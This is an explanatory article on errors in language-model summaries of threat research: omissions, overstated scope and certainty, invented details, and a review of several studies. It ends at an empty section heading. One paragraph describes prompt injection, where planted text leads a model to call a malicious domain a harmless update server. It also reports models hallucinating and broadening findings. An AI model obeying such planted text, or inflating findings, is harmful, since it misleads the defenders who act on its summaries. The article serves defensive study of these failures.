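# Model-Written Summaries of Threat Research: What Goes Wrong and How Security Teams Can Check Them

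## Threat research, its caveats, and how models summarise it

Threat research is published work on attackers, malware, vulnerabilities and defences. Security companies, government agencies, academics and independent researchers write it, and network defenders use it to decide what to fix, what to block and what to watch for. Few teams can keep up with all of it, so many now start from a summary written by a large language model. How far they can rely on that summary depends on what the original contained and which parts a summary can lose without anyone noticing.

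### What security teams read

A threat report, usually from a security vendor, describes an attacker or a campaign, including who the victims were, how the attackers got in, which tools they used and what traces they left. A vulnerability advisory is shorter and covers a flaw in a product, the affected versions and any fix. Security papers describe an attack or a defence and report how it performed in tests. The headline result is often a rate, such as the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Analysts collect and compare this material to produce cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which an organisation uses to decide what to defend and how. One of the main users is the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems and responds to attacks.

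Advisories refer to flaws by CVE identifier, the public catalogue number of a known software vulnerability. Each identifier has a prefix, a year and a sequence number, as in CVE-2014-54321, a sample from Jericho's *The Rundown* (2021). The catalogue changed its format in 2014 because 9,999 numbers a year would no longer be enough. Each published identifier has a record, which must contain at least one affected product, the type of flaw, a prose description and a public reference under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Listing fixed versions is only recommended.

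Those requirements do not include a measure of urgency. For years NIST, the US standards agency, tried to fill the gap by adding severity scores and product lists to every record in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST stopped trying to cover them all (NIST, 2026). Since April 2026 it has given priority to flaws in critical software. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists two other priority groups, flaws that US authorities know attackers are exploiting and flaws in software that the federal government uses. Records for other flaws may contain no NIST analysis for a model to summarise.

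Threat reports also carry indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) explain in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* why these need careful handling. A hash identifies one file almost without error, but an attacker can change it by recompiling the code. An IP address is harder to change, but it may belong to a cloud provider that regularly reassigns it to different customers. Defenders therefore want to know where an indicator came from, how fresh it is and how confident its finder was. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is one of the standard formats that organisations use to exchange indicators by machine.

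Attackers can change an address more easily than their behaviour. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK. Each ATT&CK technique has its own number (phishing is T1566) and belongs to one or more tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues during an attack. MITRE also revises the catalogue, and its *Updates* (2026) dates version 20 to 13 October.

### From article to finished report

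*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark drawn from Microsoft's own threat-intelligence work, describes three stages in how an analyst handles an article about, for example, a new malware campaign. In triage, the analyst judges from the article's subject and target whether it matters, then rejects it or gives it a priority. In deep search, the analyst follows the article's links and looks for other documents on the same incident. In drafting, the analyst writes a report based on the original article, adding indicators, ATT&CK techniques, a timeline and mitigations until further searching finds nothing new. Microsoft's analysts estimate that the work typically takes several hours per article.

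That is the time a model might save. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model*, describe a working system at Cisco, where the subject happens to be attacks on language models themselves. Every night, software collects the previous day's papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with security blogs, vulnerability databases and vendor feeds. It removes duplicates, extracts the text and gives each item a priority score:

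P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

Here T is the priority of the attack techniques, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source and E is the ease of carrying out the attack. The score ranges from 0 to 5. Preprints get a lower S because they have not been peer reviewed and are sometimes theoretical. For example, a preprint with T = 5, M = 4, E = 4 and S = 1 scores 10/3, or about 3.3. If a source with S = 5 described the same attack, it would score about 4.7.

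Items above a threshold go into a queue. When an analyst picks one up, a language model can read the extracted text and draft a report. The draft contains a threat summary with key takeaways, the technical details, the potential impact (including the attack success rates the source reported), an example of the attack, the skills it needs and ideas for detecting it. The analyst then checks the draft against the original source for accuracy and completeness. The platform publishes the reports to an internal knowledge base to be reviewed and finalised. Security, engineering and product teams can search the knowledge base.

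Having a person compare the draft with the original is a sensible safeguard, but the draft's listed contents include neither the conditions under which the researchers measured a success rate nor the credibility score that may have pushed a preprint down the queue. The queue screen also shows success rates next to the title, where 90% against a small unprotected model looks much like 90% against a commercial product with filters. Swanda and colleagues don't report how often analysts had to correct the drafts, so although their paper is good evidence that companies work this way, it provides none about the accuracy of the summaries.

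### How common this is, and how few teams measure it

Most current adoption figures come from vendor-sponsored surveys by SANS Institute, a security training company. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), based on 401 responses gathered between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 45% of organisations use AI in their CTI programmes, mainly to summarise data and write reports. The *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026) from SOCRadar, one of the survey's seven sponsors, adds that another 32% plan to adopt AI and that summarising and report writing are the most common uses, at 56%. AI in some form is more common in SOCs, though it is often loosely managed. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs, but a defined workflow for those tools in only 36%.

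A third survey, reported in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that 51% of security teams use generative AI to explain threats and 40% to write incident reports, while 35% use AI to summarise security issues. The survey covered 536 practitioners and had 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft (SANS Institute, 2026). *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by Flashpoint, a vendor, on agents, which are models that carry out a chain of steps on their own. It found that 25% of organisations use agents in production for threat intelligence and another 20% are running pilots. All of these figures are self-reported, and several of the sponsors sell the tools in question. The figures are probably good enough to show that summarising with AI is now routine, but not to support much more precise claims.

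About two-thirds of respondents to the AI survey also said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. The question covered every kind of tool, so the share for summaries alone could be higher or lower. Most teams would struggle to work out how often summaries mislead them, since Bromiley found that only 37% track precision and 25% track recall.

Precision is the percentage of the items a tool reports that are correct. Recall is the percentage of the items it should have reported that it actually included. Suppose a threat report lists ten malicious IP addresses and a model's summary lists eight, six of which match the report. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. A summary that listed only one address, correctly, would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%. An analyst who checks only the addresses in the summary can measure its precision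 but will not find the four that are missing.

### The caveats a summary has to keep

A caveat is a statement in the source that limits a finding, and security writing contains many of them. Caveats are harder to summarise than lists of addresses, because an address is either right or wrong.

Many caveats concern scope, meaning what the researchers tested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports progress on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and on simulations of multi-step attacks. Neither is a live company network with defenders watching it. Tests that look alike can also differ in scope.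 The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on the same model, covers one exploit-writing benchmark with the standard security protections switched off and another with them on.

The main argument of that review depends on an evaluation confound, which is a feature of a test, other than the one under study, that could explain its result. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI assessed the two separately. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It had no suitable benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it used counts of reported flaws. Reported serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025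 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

That may be partly the result of spending on the search, which jumped at the same time. Anthropic's programme for its partners came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, got one low-severity flaw and four false positives from Mythos Preview. That is a precision of 20%, with recall unknown because nobody knows how many flaws are left. The maintainers still remarked on how few false positives there were. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that an advance in finding them on a fixed budget was not clear. "Mythos is a leap in AI hacking" is therefore a fair summary of the result for exploiting flaws, but not of the result for finding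 them.

Attribution, or naming who is behind an attack, usually comes with a degree of confidence. Paine and colleagues discuss indicators for APT33, the label for a group of intrusions that analysts ascribe to one actor. They write that finding these indicators on a network is "likely indicative of APT33 targeting" and "could indicate potential compromise". The hedges deliberately differ in strength, because targeting is likely but compromise is only possible. Some intelligence organisations define such words on formal scales.

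The reliability of the source also matters. Cisco, for example, marks down preprints. Similarly, a contested vulnerability record may carry a "disputed" tag. The CVE Program requires its members to show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record, but this requirement doesn't apply to a company's in-house summariser.

Finally, findings are tied to dates and versions. Some commentators judged Mythos Preview no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and according to Epoch AI this view had some basis, because some of the published tests had used an early version of the model. Anthropic mapped the activity of accounts it had investigated to version 18 of the ATT&CK catalogue and found examples of all 14 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that the next version split one of those tactics, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Without a version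 number, the phrase "all ATT&CK tactics" now covers a category that the analysis never used.

### Four ways to go wrong

A summary is faithful when it matches its source in content, scope and certainty. The simplest way to fall short is omission. For example, an advisory might cover two flaws and report that attackers are already exploiting the one with the lower severity score. If the summary keeps the scores but leaves out the exploitation, the security team patches the wrong flaw first, even though every statement in the summary is true.

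An overstated summary reports the finding but omits its limits. For example, "Likely indicative of targeting" becomes "APT33 has compromised the network", and the team takes working machines offline to rebuild them. When a summary draws on several documents, overstatement often takes the form of smoothing, in which the conclusion is broader or more decisive than the documents together support. Precision and recall on a list of indicators do not detect overstatement, because every address and CVE number can be correct even when the sentence containing them is wrong.

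An invented detail is one that appears in the summary but not in the source, such as an IP address with one wrong digit. A firewall rule based on that address could block a supplier. People make such errors too, and Paine and colleagues note from experience that mistakes in copying indicators are common during busy incidents. Readers can at least catch an invented detail by looking for it in the original.

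In manipulation, an attacker writes or alters the source, such as a blog post, log file or code comment, to mislead the model or its reader. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in the source for the model to treat as an instruction, for example to describe a certain domain as a harmless update server. If an analyst then adds the domain to the list of trusted sites, the malware can reach its operators. The attacker can also plant a false statement without any hidden instructions. A model that repeats the statement has summarised the source faithfully, so an analyst who checks the summary against the source will find no discrepancy.

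## One threat-intelligence study compared with summaries of it

These errors are easiest to see when a paper is compared with shorter accounts of it. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested how well language models find facts in threat reports. They posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025 and presented it that August at ARES, a security conference. Their abstract and an online summary differ from the full text in different ways.

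### What the researchers tested

Earlier studies had reported that models could extract facts from threat intelligence with high precision, but most had tested them on single sentences or short paragraphs. Mezzi and colleagues used 350 complete reports, which averaged 3,009 words and ran as long as 21,569. Each report covers one campaign, a series of attacks by one group, and the campaigns date from 2008 to 2020. Their writers ranged from security vendors to enthusiasts with blogs. The dataset includes hand-checked correct answers.

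The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. All date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models security teams use in late 2026. Newer tests, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, also follow analysts' daily work more closely.

In the main task, extraction, the model received a whole report and filled in four fields:

- the name of the attacking group
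- the campaign, which combines the group's name with the start date
- the CVE identifiers of the flaws that the group exploited
- the attack vector, or way in, such as an infected email attachment

The prompt listed the attack vectors the model could choose from. In a second task, the model received a group's name and description, but no report. It had to recall from its training the group's country, type (for example, criminal or state-backed), goals and attack vectors, and the flaws the group exploited.

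Neither task required a prose summary, so the study measures whether models can find some of the facts that a good summary needs, but not whether they would keep the caveats.

The researchers ran each task in three ways. In the zero-shot version, the models had only instructions. In the few-shot version, the prompt also contained a few worked examples. For the third, the researchers fine-tuned the models by training them further on sample reports with the correct answers. They reserved 70% of the dataset for examples and training and tested on the remaining 30%, or 105 reports.

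### How accurate the models were

The table gives the range of extraction results across the three models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Field | Precision, zero-shot | Recall, zero-shot | F1, zero-shot | F1, few-shot | F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group name | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.58–0.61 |
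| CVE identifiers | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.56–0.75 | 0.67–0.87 |

The CVE results matter most to a team deciding what to patch. With instructions alone, the models missed 10% to 13% of the flaws that the attackers had exploited, and 28% to 33% of the identifiers they listed were not in the answer key for that campaign. Threat reports often mention other groups and earlier attacks, and Mezzi and colleagues suspect that the models mistook this background for the campaign itself, so an identifier could count as an error even though it appears in the report. The researchers don't say how many of the identifiers counted as errors were invented.

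The study also doesn't compare the models with human analysts or set a threshold for acceptable performance. Some of the scores may overstate the models' ability because the reports are old and public, and, as Mezzi and colleagues note, the models should already have had information about the groups. The models could perform worse on a report about a new attacker.

Worked examples improved the CVE scores of all three models but lowered the scores for group names. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but made every model worse at naming the group. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. With 105 test reports, chance alone can move a score of 0.84 by about 0.07 in either direction, which is as much as Gemini's and Mistral's scores for group names fell when they had examples.

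The fine-tuning results have another problem. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have identical precision, recall and F1 scores, to two decimal places, on all four extraction fields and all five fields of the memory task. Two models are very unlikely to match on 27 numbers, so a copying error seems possible. The same figures appear in the March version (Mezzi and colleagues) and the July revision.

Without a report, the models did much worse on some questions. They named the right country for 70% to 78% of groups but recalled only 6% to 17% of the flaws those groups had exploited. GPT-4o identified the type of group correctly half the time, and the other two models did so 2% of the time. With examples in the prompt, those two scored 54% and 36%, which suggests that they had been misinterpreting the categories rather than lacking information about the groups.

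### Whether repeated answers agreed

A security team might run the same report through a model twice and get two different lists of flaws to patch. To test for this, Mezzi and colleagues gave each model the same inputs ten times, using settings that make the output as repeatable as possible. They resampled the ten results many times, averaged each resample, and used the 5th and 95th percentiles of those averages as an interval for the average score.

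The intervals for extraction are narrow. According to the paper's text, none is wider than 0.02, but the published interval for fine-tuned GPT-4o's CVE recall runs from 0.71 to 0.74. The widest interval in the memory task is 0.06. The paper gives intervals only for the few-shot and fine-tuned versions, not for models given only instructions, which is how many analysts would use them.

The intervals are a poor measure of consistency, although on these numbers "inconsistent" sounds like a strong word for the extraction results. Suppose a report lists two exploited flaws, and a model finds only the first on Monday and only the second on Tuesday. Its recall is 50% both times and the interval has a width of zero, yet the team would patch different flaws on the two days. Mezzi and colleagues treat a width of zero as a sign that the model returned the same output every time, which doesn't follow.

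An interval for an average is also narrower than the spread of individual runs, and the paper's results suggest that single runs vary more. For campaigns, few-shot GPT-4o scored 0.72 in the main results, which is outside the interval of 0.69 to 0.70 from the ten repeats. A count of how often individual answers changed would have shown how much runs differ, but the paper doesn't include one.

### How the study scored confidence

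Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. When software accepts or discards answers based on the model's confidence, it could accept a wrong attribution from an overconfident model or discard an underconfident model's report of a flaw that the team needs to fix.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Mezzi and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a field to get the confidence for that answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a confidence of about 0.85. Long answers so tend to get lower confidence than short ones, whatever their accuracy. This calculated confidence also differs from the confidence an analyst reads in a summary,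 which the model expresses in words such as "likely" or "confirmed".

The researchers used two standard scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, or bins, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are correct and conf_b is their average confidence. The Brier score works on individual answers:

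Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 0.9 confidence and gets three of them right, so it is overconfident by 0.3 in that bin. It gives the other five with 0.5 confidence and gets four right, so it is underconfident by 0.3 in that bin. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. The squared errors add up to 1.65 in the first bin and 1.25 in the second, so the Brier score is 2.90/10 = 0.29. Neither score shows that the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other.

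The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0, but its Brier score is 0.21.

### Whether GPT-4o was overconfident

The researchers could get token probabilities only from GPT-4o, so all the calibration results come from that model. With zero-shot prompting, its expected calibration error (ECE) for extraction was 0.13 for attack vectors, 0.16 for group names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for CVE identifiers. Adding examples to the prompt increased all four errors. Fine-tuning lowered the error for CVE identifiers to 0.18 but raised it for campaigns to 0.48.

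Those are large errors, but their direction is unclear. On campaigns, zero-shot GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and had an ECE of 0.25. If its confidence was the same for every answer, that confidence could have been 97%, which would be badly overconfident, or 47%, which would be badly underconfident. The Brier score doesn't distinguish these cases, because both give 0.26, the published value.

The appendix contains no average confidence figures and no plot of confidence against accuracy, but its results give some support for calling GPT-4o "overconfident" when it answers from memory. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o got none of the CVE identifiers right and had an ECE of 0.91. Because every answer was wrong, its confidence could only be too high. In the few-shot test, it got the type of group right 44% of the time and had an ECE of 0.57. Underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE larger than the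 accuracy, so this result also points to overconfidence. The published figures don't establish that GPT-4o is overconfident when reading reports.

Even the size of the errors is somewhat uncertain. Mezzi and colleagues cite sources for the two scores but don't give formulas or the number of bins, and some results don't fit the standard definitions. For attack vectors recalled from memory, the fine-tuned model has a Brier score of 1.00 and an ECE of 0.87. A Brier score of 1.00 would normally mean that practically every answer was wrong at full confidence, so the ECE should also be about 1. The researchers may have used different definitions or calculated the scores on different sets of answers.

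### Whether longer reports caused the errors

One of the paper's headings is "Longer reports, worse output", and its main numerical support for this claim is a comparison with earlier studies. Two of those studies used sentences averaging 20 and 18 words and reported precision of 0.89 and 0.83. A third used paragraphs averaging 106 words and reported 0.88. Mezzi and colleagues found a precision of 0.76 on reports averaging 3,009 words.

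These studies used texts of different lengths, but they also used different source material and asked for different kinds of information, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to length alone. In the new study, models named the attacking group in full-length reports with a precision of 0.87 to 0.89, about as good as the best result on single sentences. The new study's average is lower because the other fields were harder.

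The paper also uses a single report to illustrate the problem. A model extracted everything correctly from one paragraph but added wrong answers when given the whole report. That is a better comparison because the task stays the same, but it is only one case. The researchers could have repeated it for all 350 reports, or compared the scores for the shortest and longest ones. Their explanation is still plausible, because a longer report can mention more groups and older attacks that a model could confuse with the campaign.

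### The paper beside its abstract and an online summary

Mike Young's web page *Large Language Models are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, which has almost the same title as the paper, is a "Plain English Papers summary" of the research. The page has no date and no statement about whether a language model wrote any of it, so its errors are not evidence about model-written summaries in particular.

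| Point | Full paper | Abstract | Online summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2 | "three state-of-the-art LLMs" | GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini "and others" |
| Reports | 350, averaging 3,009 words; 105 for the few-shot and fine-tuned tests | 350 | "real threat intelligence reports", no number |
| Tasks | Fill in four fields from a report; recall facts about a group | "CTI tasks" | Summarise reports, extract technical indicators, answer questions, analyse malware |
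| Accuracy | Zero-shot precision 0.53–0.89, recall 0.72–0.90 | Insufficient, no figures | Serious errors, no figures |
| Invented details | No separate count | No mention | Models "consistently hallucinate", with examples |
| Effect of length | One illustration and a comparison between unlike studies | Insufficient performance on "real-size reports" | Hallucination rates "rose dramatically" as reports got longer |
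| Repeated runs | Intervals up to 0.03 wide for extraction and 0.06 for recall from memory | "inconsistent" | No mention |
| Confidence | Poor calibration in GPT-4o, direction mostly unclear | "overconfident" | Models sometimes "confidently" invent threats; no calibration results |
| Examples and fine-tuning | Mixed effects, with some doubtful figures | "only partially improve the results" | Fine-tuning not extensively tested |

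According to the online summary, one model invented a malware strain called "TrickLoader" while analysing a report about another threat. None of the four versions of the preprint mentions TrickLoader or any Claude model, and none measures a hallucination rate. Young lists file hashes, IP addresses and malware names among the things the models struggled to identify, but the researchers did not ask the models for any of these. The summary also omits Mistral Large 2, which the researchers did test.

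Young is right that the study didn't test retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. He is also right that it didn't examine how analysts work with models and check their output. His advice to verify model output before acting on it is sensible, and the study's real results support it well enough without the invented ones.

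### Where each error came in

The abstract had already dropped several caveats. It describes the models in general as "overconfident", but the calibration results cover only one model, and their direction is clear only for some answers from memory. It also describes the models as "inconsistent" without giving the size of the variation. Because it doesn't name the models, a reader in 2026 can't tell that they are two years old. An accurate summary of the abstract alone could therefore still overstate the results.

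On fine-tuning and worked examples, though, the abstract is closer to the results than the discussion is. The abstract says the two techniques "only partially improve" performance, while the discussion says they do not improve it. The tables show several improvements, including Gemini's large gain on attack vectors.

Young's summary also omits the number of reports and the inconsistency, both of which are in the abstract. The abstract mentions fine-tuning too, but the summary says the study didn't extensively test it. The researchers actually fine-tuned all three models and devoted a third of their accuracy results to fine-tuning. The summary's wrong models, additional tasks and TrickLoader story appear in neither the abstract nor the full text.

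The claim about length got stronger in two steps. Mezzi and colleagues based a confident heading on a weak comparison and one illustration. Young then reported the claim as a measured rise in hallucinations and slightly misquoted the paper's wording as "longer reports led to worse output". Correcting the quotation would not fix the overstatement, because the original heading also goes further than the evidence.

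This published summary contains omissions, overstatements and invented details, and some of the overstatements started with the researchers themselves. One example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and this summary may well be worse than most because its errors are unusually visible. Estimating that would require many summaries, chosen before anyone knew how accurate they were, and a record of how each one was written.

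Some errors also take more work to find than others. A reader can learn from the abstract that the study included three models and that the researchers tried fine-tuning. The abstract contains no names or examples, so finding the wrong model names or the TrickLoader story requires the full paper, where a text search for "Claude" or "TrickLoader" takes seconds. A reader has to read the methods to learn that the study never measured hallucinations. To see that "overconfident" goes too far, a reader has to know what the two calibration scores measure and compare them with the accuracy figures, some of which are in the appendix.

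## Experiments comparing summaries with their sources

Researchers estimate how often summaries go wrong by comparing many of them with their sources. The main experiments used medical and machine-learning papers rather than threat reports, and their error rates depend heavily on what counted as an error.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Suppose a threat report states that "attackers may have used the flaw to steal data". The summary "attackers used the flaw to steal data" takes all seven of its words from the report but turns a suspicion into a fact. "Data theft through this vulnerability is possible but unconfirmed" keeps the report's meaning but shares only one word with it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues,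 2026) notes that such scores depend on wording and fail to capture meaning.

A more direct method splits the summary into separate claims and checks each one against a passage. If the passage supports nine claims out of ten, the summary scores 0.9. The score depends on which texts the checker accepts as support. For example, a person summarising an advisory might add the correct date of a patch that the vendor released later, and a checker using only the advisory would treat that date as invented. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a comparison of human summaries with those of five models. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, and recovered when the researchers allowed outside sources.

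Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Sheth and colleagues tested such judges and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful texts that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful texts that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. With their best method, a large Qwen model averaged 82% on answers drawn from retrieved passages and 75% on news summaries. Those averages exclude English, where the judge may do better.

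A judge with 75% balanced accuracy produces many false alarms when most summaries are faithful. Suppose it checks 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are unfaithful, and is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It catches 75 of the unfaithful summaries but also flags 225 faithful ones, so only a quarter of its warnings are correct. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements, reports in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that both specialised detectors and model judges still struggle to identify such statements. Judges can also favour their own writing, so Liu and colleagues ignored each model's verdicts on its own summaries.

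### When every sentence has a citation

Checking claims one at a time can miss smoothing across several documents. Suppose a security team asks a model whether filters stop prompt injection, and the model finds three papers. Paper A reports that a filter blocked 96% of a public collection of attacks. Paper B reports that a different filter blocked 93% of attacks on an email assistant. In Paper C, attackers who rewrote their text after each failure got past both filters most of the time.

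The model's summary gives the two percentages, mentions that researchers are studying attackers who adapt, and concludes that filters are a reliable defence. Each sentence has a citation, and papers A and B partly support the conclusion. A checker that tests only whether some cited passage supports each claim could pass the whole summary. To find the error, the checker must also compare the conclusion with paper C and decide how much paper C should weaken it.

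### How often summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

The researchers looked for three kinds of broad statement in how each text reported its results:

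- a claim about a whole category rather than the people studied, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense rather than the past, such as a treatment that "is safe" rather than "was safe"
- a recommendation rather than a description, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients" rather than "OCD patients benefit from CBT"

The researchers counted a text as generalised if it had at least one of these, and called a summary an overgeneralisation if it was generalised but its original was not. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them. The coders agreed well, with kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

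The table shows how many of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts were generalised. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% were.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
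| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 is the difference between these figures and the abstracts' 20%. The difference is net because a few summaries were narrower than their originals. For example, with a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, for a net rise of 45.

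Claude did best overall, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using it for scientific summaries because its output did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the share of generalised texts from 20% to 40%. ChatGPT-4.5 reached 41%, and the paper lists it among the models that did differ significantly. But its p-value of 0.047 is above the study's corrected threshold of 0.025, so the two models should probably be treated alike.

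The effect also comes almost entirely from the medical abstracts. Subtracting the medical counts from the published totals shows that 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals were already generalised. With a plain request, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of those abstracts were generalised, as were 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. By this definition, a summary can't overgeneralise if its source is already generalised, so the measured rate depends on how cautiously the sources are worded.

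### Why asking for accuracy may not help

Telling the models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalised summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's share of generalised summaries rose from 46% to 87%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, but they didn't test this explanation. They also tried only one wording, so the result may not hold for other instructions about accuracy.

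Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, had a larger effect. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Many chat applications don't let users change this setting.

### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full medical articles, the researchers had summaries by experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly more general than the articles, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds that a model's summary was generalised were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's.

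The study's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is a common mistake. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If 30% of the human summaries were generalised, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or 68% of summaries, so the models would be a little over twice as likely to generalise.

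News coverage then broadened the result further. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, none of them from Llama.

### Whether a broader statement is an error

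Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study counts every broader statement as a mistake. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, which may involve some generalisation. He argues that abstracts are unusually restrained, while authors routinely go further in their discussion sections. The study can therefore show that summaries depart from the wording of abstracts, but it can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

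Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They write that broad statements can be proper when the evidence justifies them, and they did not judge whether it did. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until it turns out to have changed the meaning. He also said, in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that many of the originals had no problematic generalisations and that the models introduced them in their summaries.

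Some of the errors the study counted matter more than others. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with them. Few doctors would act differently because of the tense. Another abstract reported that a procedure on leg veins was safe and "could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", which is a much stronger claim and might change a decision. Since the study counts both as errors, its percentages are an upper bound on the share of summaries that became misleading in these ways.

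The needs of summary writing don't fully explain the gap between models and people, though. The *NEJM Journal Watch* pieces are also summaries, and they stay close to the scope of the articles. But experts wrote them for other experts, and press officers might have done worse. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and models interpret such statements differently, so how much the broader wording matters also depends on the audience.

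### What happens when a model reads only the abstract

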